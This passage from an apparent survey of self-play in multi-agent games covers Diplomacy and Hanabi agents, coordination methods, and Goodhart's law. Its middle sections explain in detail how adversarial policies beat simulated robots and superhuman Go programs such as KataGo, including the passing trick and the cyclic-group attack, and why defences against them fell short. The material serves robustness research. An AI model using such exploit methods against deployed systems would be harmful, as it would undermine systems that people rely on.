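The first two rows don't fit a simple ranking, because DORA and SearchBot each scored below an equal share when outnumbered. The next two rows are the most informative, because those agents came from the same algorithm with different random seeds, yet each still did badly among copies of the other.

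Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria. Two players who attack a third have to settle which unit attacks and which one supports it. Either arrangement works, but the attack fails if the players expect different ones. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't rule out the possibility that DORA's networks are simply inaccurate in positions that never arise when it plays copies of itself.

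### Keeping self-play close to human play

The following year, much the same team built an agent called Diplodocus that improves through self-play without losing touch with human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. In self-play, each player then chooses a policy π to maximise

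(expected score of π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Magnetic mirror descent uses the same kind of penalty, but here the reference policy comes from people. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy under this penalty chooses action a with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the reference policy's probability of choosing a, Q(a) is the action's expected score, and λ is the penalty's weight.

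Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, but B is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the policy chooses B about 15% of the time, still close to human play. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time.

When planning, Diplodocus models players as having different values of λ. Those with a high λ stick closely to human habits, while those with a low λ mostly pursue points. In actual games it plays with a low λ, so it can plan around human-like partners without copying their mistakes.

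An agent that started with human-trained networks and then learned without a penalty for departing from human play drifted away from human moves. It scored 15% in a mixed pool of agents, where two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people and four agents. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and each agent played 50 games. One agent, BRBot, had trained as an approximate best response to the imitation policy.

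| Agent | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is good evidence that staying close to human play helped. Bakhtin and colleagues caution, however, that the tournament results do not clearly distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best people. DORA's score is close to an equal share, so it played about as well as an average participant, whereas it dominated the two-player version.

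### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Good teams therefore agree on extra meanings for hints.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play, using different seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when playing with one another. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the partner's first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

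Other-Play, the remedy in the title, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. If J is the team's average score and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, it chooses the policy π that maximises

the average over all φ of J(π, φ(π))

In Hanabi, φ shuffles the names of the colours. The two players see different shuffles, so one player's blue hint may look red to the other, and a rule such as "blue means discard" fails in training. In the driving game, φ swaps left and right half the time. Keeping left then scores 0 on average and stopping scores 1, so agents trained with Other-Play learn to stop.

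Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed their scores with copies of themselves. Adding a second task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised the first score to 22.07. But some private conventions survive this training because they treat every colour alike. One agent, for example, used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

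Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so compatibility between training runs does not guarantee compatibility with people. It may better predict compatibility with agents that other builders train using the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested 11 versions of Other-Play with different learning code in the card game Yokai. Agents scored 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from the same one.

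Other-Play works only if its designers know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Forkel and colleagues avoided this requirement by rewarding random choices much more strongly than usual. They proved that, for a policy stored as a table, a large enough reward makes training reach the same policy from any starting point. In the driving game, the agents stop favouring one side once the weight on randomness passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. In Hanabi, agents trained in separate runs of a standard algorithm with a high weight achieved nearly perfect scores when paired. In Yokai, however, the weight needed to make all runs agree produced very poor play.

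Language models have recently done much better in some of these games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had the models write policies as computer programs and improve the programs using only self-play results. The main test was Overcooked V2, a cooking game with six kitchen layouts. The table shows the range of average scores across the layouts when partners came from separate runs.

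| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −81 | 40 |
| Other-Play | −11 | 62 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 137 | 211 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, which is stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one model. The models may have learned similar ideas of sensible teamwork from human writing, which agents trained from scratch lack. In Hanabi, though, the programs scored below the strongest trained agents, both when playing with copies of themselves and when playing with partners from other runs.

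### Which many-player games keep a guarantee

Programs trained by self-play have also beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that could explain such successes, and found two conditions that together limit how badly a self-play policy can do against new opponents.

The first is that the game nearly breaks up into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players. If sᵢ is player i's policy, then player i's payoff must be approximately

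uᵢ(s) ≈ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where j runs over the other players, and uᵢⱼ + uⱼᵢ is constant for each pair. The largest error in this approximation is δ.

The second condition concerns equilibria of the approximating game. At any equilibrium or near-equilibrium, no player may be able to gain more than γ within one of the pair games by changing policy, even if the change would cost them elsewhere. With n players, a policy's payoff can then fall below its training level by at most

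(n − 1)γ + 2δ

In each pair game, the player loses what the opponent gains, so each of the n − 1 opponents can take at most γ. The opponents can't take more by teaming up, because the pair games are separate. The 2δ term covers the approximation error, once for the training payoff and once for the payoff against new opponents. The result applies to learning methods that, in the long run, do at least as well on average as any fixed policy would have done.

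MacQueen and Wright show why the second condition is necessary with a three-player game that breaks up exactly, so δ = 0. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or the other. An attack on player 0 takes one point if player 0 relaxes and nothing if player 0 defends. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out, but if only one attacks the other, the attacker takes one point.

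Suppose player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and this is an equilibrium because if player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would gain a point there and lose one to player 2. But if both attackers switch to attacking player 0, player 0 loses two points. Within each pair game, an attacker could gain one point from player 0, so γ = 1 at this equilibrium. The formula then gives exactly that loss, (3 − 1) × 1 = 2.

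They also measured both quantities in three-player Leduc poker, around policies from 900 self-play runs. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, so policies from different runs could lose only a little when they played each other. In a tiny version of Hanabi, δ was 0.5, and policies from different runs could lose the entire payoff of 1.

The Leduc figures cover only opponents that trained the same way. Full-size poker was too large to measure, so the explanation of its success remains a conjecture. Diplomacy seems to fit the first condition poorly, because whether an attack succeeds can depend on two players' orders together, and a sum of pair games can't represent that exactly.

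### Adversaries that sabotage the game

Another way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with an adversary that looks for its weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters did. When players share interests, the adversary can more easily lower the agent's score by sabotaging the game. Suppose one driver can also block the road, which gives both drivers −3 whatever the other does. An adversary rewarded for lowering the other driver's score will always block, and the other driver will learn nothing because every choice earns it −3.

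Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They rule it out by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Blocking is never a best response, because stopping always earns a higher reward. Against a driver who keeps left, the most harmful policy still allowed is to keep right. That exposes a real weakness, which the driver can fix by learning to stop.

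It is hard to impose this requirement directly, so rational policy gradient gives the adversary a special training partner, called a manipulator. Each update works as follows:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and adjusts its policy only to raise its own score.
2. The adjusted adversary plays with the agent under test.
3. The manipulator changes its own policy so that the adversary's next adjustment will lower that agent's score further.

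The adversary therefore never receives a reward for doing harm. The manipulator can steer the adversary only by changing which policy works best in their shared game. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

They first applied the method to an algorithm that looks for different ways to play by training agents to score well with their own copies and badly with others. In a small Overcooked kitchen, the original algorithm's agents scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other. The second score was low because the agents stood in front of the plates to stop their partners from serving food, not because their strategies were very different. With rational policy gradient, both scores were 240, which suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible ways to play.

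The method also found a real weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself. The agent played as if both cooks would move clockwise. When its partner moved anticlockwise, each waited for the other to get out of the way, and the score fell to 4.6.

Rational policy gradient can miss weaknesses, though. In a coin-collecting game, one version of the attack left a self-play agent with a score of 0.96, while another reduced it to 0.16. Training for diversity with rational policy gradient took about six times as long as ordinary self-play. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the adversary's final policy will meet their requirement.

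## 2019 to 2026: opponents trained only to win, and the defeat of superhuman Go programs

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a policy trained only to beat one fixed agent, called the victim. From 2019 onwards, adversaries beat simulated robots and then Go programs far stronger than any human, without being good at the games. Two-player zero-sum games suit this kind of test because an adversary can lower the victim's score only by raising its own. When players share interests, an adversary can also lower the victim's score by making the outcome worse for both.

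### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained for simulated contests such as penalty shoot-outs and sumo wrestling. Each agent controlled a jointed body and observed the positions of its own and its opponent's joints. The agents had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

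The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary learned with a standard reinforcement-learning method and received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It could play the victim as often as needed but had no access to the victim's network.

In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The table shows how often two blockers won. The "masked" runner uses the same policy as the normal one but receives a fixed, typical position for the blocker instead of its real position.

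| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The adversary falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner fails to reach the line. A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost always beats the adversary. The adversary's success therefore depends on what the runner observes rather than on physically blocking it.

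The adversary had found particular positions that made the victim act badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain its wins, because opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo. Those opponents did win 30–50% of penalty shoot-outs.

In sumo, falling over loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots were harder to attack than human-shaped ones, perhaps because they have fewer joints for an adversary to put in unusual positions.

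Gleave and colleagues also trained victims further against their adversaries. The extra training protected a victim from the adversary it had faced, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim.

### A defence with many opponents

A single opponent may provide too little variety. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) therefore trained an agent against many opponents, which had the same design and goal but started from different random networks. Training alternated between improving the opponents against the fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all of them. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so n opponents took n + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

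They tested the method in laser tag, changing the rules so that the tagged player loses a point when the tagger gains one, which makes the game zero-sum. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average, though some of the self-play agents were hard to beat. Adversaries generally needed longer to start winning when the main agent had trained against a population of 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations gave more protection. But training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play.

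The other test was a game in which one agent has to work out from its opponent's movements which of two landmarks is the target. Adversaries did no better against the defended agents than ordinary self-play opponents did, and using more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit. The attack had worked on undefended agents only after the researchers added a channel for messages that had no direct effect on the game. This result, like the one with the four-legged robots, suggests that agents with more to observe are easier to attack.

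### What an adversary's win rate measures

An adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins a share p of its games scores

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the players draw lots for colours, the value of the game is zero, so when an adversary wins a fraction p of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 2p − 1. If the adversary wins 75% of its games, exploitability is at least 0.5, where the maximum is 1.

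Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response, a method for making such estimates, and used it on a copy of AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the resulting opponent won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero explored 800 continuations per move. By the formula above, AlphaZero's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it.

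It is unclear whether that copy was superhuman, because it had never played people. Indirect comparisons put it anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

### How the adversary learned to beat KataGo

KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, with refinements that save computation. Its strength depends on how many continuations it explores before each move, counted in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that their main target, a network from 2022, played like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

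The adversary trained in a similar loop, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The search also had to change. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. Such a search would reject a trap that a competent player would notice. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so it valued a trap highly if KataGo was likely to fall into it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

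This fast version of the search assumes that KataGo plays without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The main results use the fast version.

An adversary that starts with a random network would lose almost every game to the finished KataGo and learn very little. The researchers therefore trained it against an early KataGo network first and moved to a later one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network with KataGo's search turned off, they gradually increased the search to 131,072 visits.

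### The passing trick

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules have no such step, and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither side. KataGo passed without capturing the stones, and the adversary then passed and won on points.

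KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, so its losses were more than a technicality. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but won only 1.2% of them. An earlier KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random moves and passed when that would win.

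The trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. The researchers also wrote a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack against this patched version, the new adversary found a much more serious weakness.

### Capturing a ring

In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group forms a ring.

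The adversary starts by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo can still save the ring, often by capturing the stones inside it, and a person who has played for only a few months might see how. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary can fill the last empty points and capture the whole ring. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

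KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. To check whether the ring caused the error, the researchers compared positions that differed by only one or two stones. Breaking the ring hardly changed the real situation on the board but drastically changed KataGo's evaluation.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that because networks of its type pass information between neighbouring points, they may follow a ring of stones around and count the same empty points more than once. A group with many empty points next to it is hard to capture, so the ring would look much safer than it is.

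Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, already well above human level, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946. At 10 million visits, the adversary's win rate was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. KataGo would take more than an hour per move at that setting on good consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more visits did not help.

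The researchers estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs, experts and beginners

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but both programs were playing at a superhuman level, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

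People could use the strategy much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs the same way.

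The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, about the level of a beginner. It may have lost some games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

These results form a cycle: KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues see this as a problem for the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that cycles become rare among very strong policies. In the idealised version of the hypothesis, cycles occur only within a layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with a beginner. The hypothesis could still hold if the top narrows only much closer to perfect play and KataGo is still in the wide part, even though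 it beats every human in ordinary games. But then superhuman strength would not be enough to make self-play safe from cycles.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, most of them picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing cyclic groups.

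Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer networks. Further training raised the cyclic attack's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Searching more helped KataGo, whose December 2023 network lost 65% of games to a cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536.

That network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. It gave away two stones where it would normally take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented the recapture. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

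KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training, and by May 2024 the attacks had almost stopped working. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which surrounded a larger group of stones and won 75% of games at the same number of visits.

Their second defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could handle the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat every earlier adversary, and the adversaries usually beat every earlier defender. Both sides were making progress by Cliff and Miller's test of playing against ancestors.

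But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the last defender at 4,096 visits. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the defenders from earlier rounds. It used less than 5% as much computation as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence gave some protection.

With the third defence, the researchers tested whether KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points, caused the vulnerability. They replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.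 After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The table compares the cyclic attacks. The computation figures include the earlier adversaries from which each one started.

| KataGo version | Adversary's computation, relative to the victim's | Adversary's win rate (KataGo's visits) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
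| Added positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Transformer | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The first figure is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took more compute. The transformer's figure is so large because its training was short. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer, but still a lot, and the attack is better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about the compute needed to exploit it.

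Pelrine also beat the defended programs by hand. Copying one cyclic attack against the December 2023 network took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while another attack worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

### Why the weakness persists

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. A transformer with more than 16 layers might still do better, because judging a large ring requires information from across the board. But the transformer also lost on 13 × 13 boards and misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where distances are shorter. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

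More search makes the attack harder but does not remove the weakness, although looking far enough ahead could in principle correct any mistake. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and found that it chose a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits. Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version set its traps further in advance, with an average of 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 before. In five positions from the final version's games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

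Another possible cause is the lack of variety in self-play. Cyclic groups are rare in ordinary games, and two copies of a network have the same blind spot. Programs that different teams built with similar training methods also share the weakness. Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause, but they haven't proved it and allow that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A good test would be to train an equally strong Go program with a varied population and then attack it, which neither Go study did.

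With more self-play of the same kind, the transformer became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original adversary. The same happened to a small convolutional network trained for comparison.

A lack of variety also doesn't fully explain why the weakness is so hard to remove. KataGo saw many cyclic groups in the added positions and the nine rounds, but it learned to handle those examples without learning a general rule about such groups. The variations look much the same to a person, and the same defence works against all of them.

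### How much the attacks prove

Wang and colleagues say it is no surprise that KataGo can lose, since no Go program plays perfectly. They had expected self-play to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, so they wanted to know how much computation it would take to find one that remained. Tseng and colleagues propose a further standard, that a program should not make game-losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid, and none of the defended versions meets it.

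KataGo is still superhuman by the usual standard of winning against ordinary opponents. People had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their study. The nine-round defender was also still superhuman, although about 107 Elo points weaker than the original. The attacks show that KataGo is highly exploitable, but they do not invalidate its results against professionals.

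The attack also requires a lot of access to the victim. The main adversary played about a million games against a victim that never changed, and its search could query the victim's network at any time. Someone who could play only a limited number of games against a private program would find this harder. But developers often freeze a system before releasing it, and Pelrine's wins show that a person can learn a strategy from attacks on one program and use it against another. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that keeps updating the victim during an attack, but did not test it.

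The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Against the undefended network, 1,206 days had been enough for a 94% win rate. Defending against a known attack also took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find faster ways to generate them.

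The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so these win rates may not apply to later versions.

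## How these failures compare with Goodhart's law in general

Goodhart's law only partly explains defeats like KataGo's. The law fits in that training raised one number while KataGo's builders cared about another. But most theory about Goodhart's law deals with a fixed, somewhat inaccurate measure of what is good. In self-play, the rules of the game determine exactly who won, so the error comes from the choice of opponent, and the opponent changes as training goes on.

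### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can make it diverge from the goal. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with examples from basketball.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
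| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds | The tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | An action changes the proxy without changing the goal | Someone takes up basketball to grow taller, because good players are tall |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different aims exploits the choice of proxy | Hopeful players lie about their height |

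Regressional failure is easy to find in self-play. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally strong versions of a policy and plays each for 100 games against an opponent it beats half the time. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the luckiest version will typically win about 59% of its games, but it will still win only half of its next games. If the versions' true win rates also vary by about five points, roughly half of any lead reflects a real difference in strength, and a version that won 60% should win about 55% in future. In that case the top version is still the best choice, and a fresh set of games gives an unbiased estimate of its strength.

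*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't really Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect from the start and selection didn't make it any worse. The objection is reasonable when we are choosing among finished versions. But luck can do more damage during training, as it did in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, where each lucky challenger altered the champion that later challengers had to beat.

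Extremal failure can happen because a simplified model is accurate only where its data came from, or because the relationship being modeled changes beyond some boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A Go network that evaluates familiar positions well and misjudges positions its training never reached seems to be extrapolating, but it is a strained example of extremal failure. In extremal failure, the pursuit of a high score leads into unfamiliar territory. A self-play score can't keep rising to an extreme, because it returns to zero whenever the new policy becomes its own opponent. KataGo's training mostly kept it among familiar positions, and an adversary steered it into unfamiliar ones.

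Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Something similar happens in self-play, because each update to the policy also changes the opponent it is measured against. A policy can also raise its score by learning one habit of its current opponent, much as a teacher can raise grades by changing them without teaching anything. But the standard causal account treats the goal and the measure as separate, while in self-play the policy is both what is measured and part of the measure. Choosing among saved versions of the policy avoids causal failure, because the choice doesn't affect how well any of them plays.

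Despite its name, adversarial failure fits ordinary self-play worst of the four, because it requires an agent whose aims differ from those of the person who chose the measure. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities wanted fewer cobras and paid for dead ones, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A self-play opponent, however, tries to win, which is what the developer wants. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a better fit, accidental steering, in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate.

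An attacker who arrives after training has opposing aims, but it looks for cases that the training score left out rather than tampering with the score. Manheim later argued that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, KataGo's defeat was an extremal failure caused by an adversary, a combination that Manheim's 2018 paper with Garrabrant allows for.

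### Proxy and goal in symbols

Let u(p, q) be the average payoff to policy p against its training opponent q. Self-play tries to raise this number. The developer's goal may be the worst result against any opponent s,

W(p) = minₛ u(p, s)

or the average result against the opponents the policy will meet later,

A(p) = Σₛ w(s) · u(p, s)

where w(s) is the share of games against opponent s. In a symmetric zero-sum game, exploitability is −W(p).

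The worst-case result W(p) is a minimum over opponents that include q, so it can't exceed the training score u(p, q). The training score can therefore overstate the worst-case result but never understate it, and the two are equal only if q is a best response to p. But A(p) can be higher or lower than the training score.

The next table shows a made-up game with five policies. Training starts from A, finds B by playing against A, and then finds C by playing against B. X and Y never appear in training, but the trained policy will play against them equally often afterwards.

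| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against X | Against Y | Worst result | Average against X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

From B to C, the training score rises from +0.2 to +0.4, while the worst result falls from −0.2 to −0.8 and the average against X and Y falls from +0.1 to −0.5. Testing C against earlier versions would not reveal this decline, because C beats both A and B.

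Part of the change in the training score comes from the change of opponent. If p₁ trained against q₁ and p₂ against q₂, then

u(p₂, q₂) − u(p₁, q₁) = [u(p₂, q₂) − u(p₁, q₂)] + [u(p₁, q₂) − u(p₁, q₁)]

The first bracket compares two policies on the same test, and the second compares one policy's results on two tests. For B and C, the brackets are 0.4 and −0.2, which add up to the observed rise of 0.2. The second bracket is always zero when the proxy is fixed.

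How closely an agent's win rate against its training partner tracks its win rate against a random player depends on the set-up. In the ten runs where Singh mixed random opponents into the training of the tile-painting agents, the two win rates had a correlation of 0.47, though ten runs are too few to establish even that. In the earlier run without random opponents, the training win rate did not indicate that the win rate against a random player had collapsed.

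### Results against unseen opponents as missing features

Self-play failures can also be compared with Goodhart's law by treating the result against each possible opponent as a separate feature. The training score includes only one or a few of these features. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about proxies of this kind. They assume that resources are limited and that improving any feature uses some of them. Under these conditions, maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, because resources used on those features could always go to the ones it includes.

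The theorem does not carry over directly to self-play. If it did, a fully trained policy would lose every game against opponents it had never met. But a policy can improve against many opponents at once. A chess program that learns to convert a won endgame, for example, does better against nearly everyone. The theorem is more relevant to the cyclic part of a game, where a gain against one style can require a loss against another.

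Neth also shows that optimising a proxy does not always make things worse, even when the features it omits are completely neglected. Suppose the true goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can be negative, and the available resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, for a total of 6, but a gain if both started at 2, for a total of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm can become arbitrarily large, but this requires a goal with no lower limit, so it does not apply to game results, where the worst outcome is losing every game.

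### Why a proxy can help at first and then do harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The average reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. They measure the difference between a proxy and the true goal by the angle between their directions.

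Suppose a walker in a room wants to get as far north as possible but follows a proxy that points 60 degrees east of north. Each metre in that direction takes the walker half a metre north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees south of due east. Each metre along the wall gains 0.64 metres in the proxy's direction, so the walker continues, even though it also moves the walker 0.34 metres south.

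Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the path of steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks with each wall. Under their stopping rule, if the goal's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, training should stop once this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. Beyond that point the path may lead away from the goal, because a path at an angle α to the proxy may be at an angle of up to α + θ to the goal, and that sum is now above 90 degrees. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and the rate drops from 1 to 0.64 at the wall, so the walker stops there.

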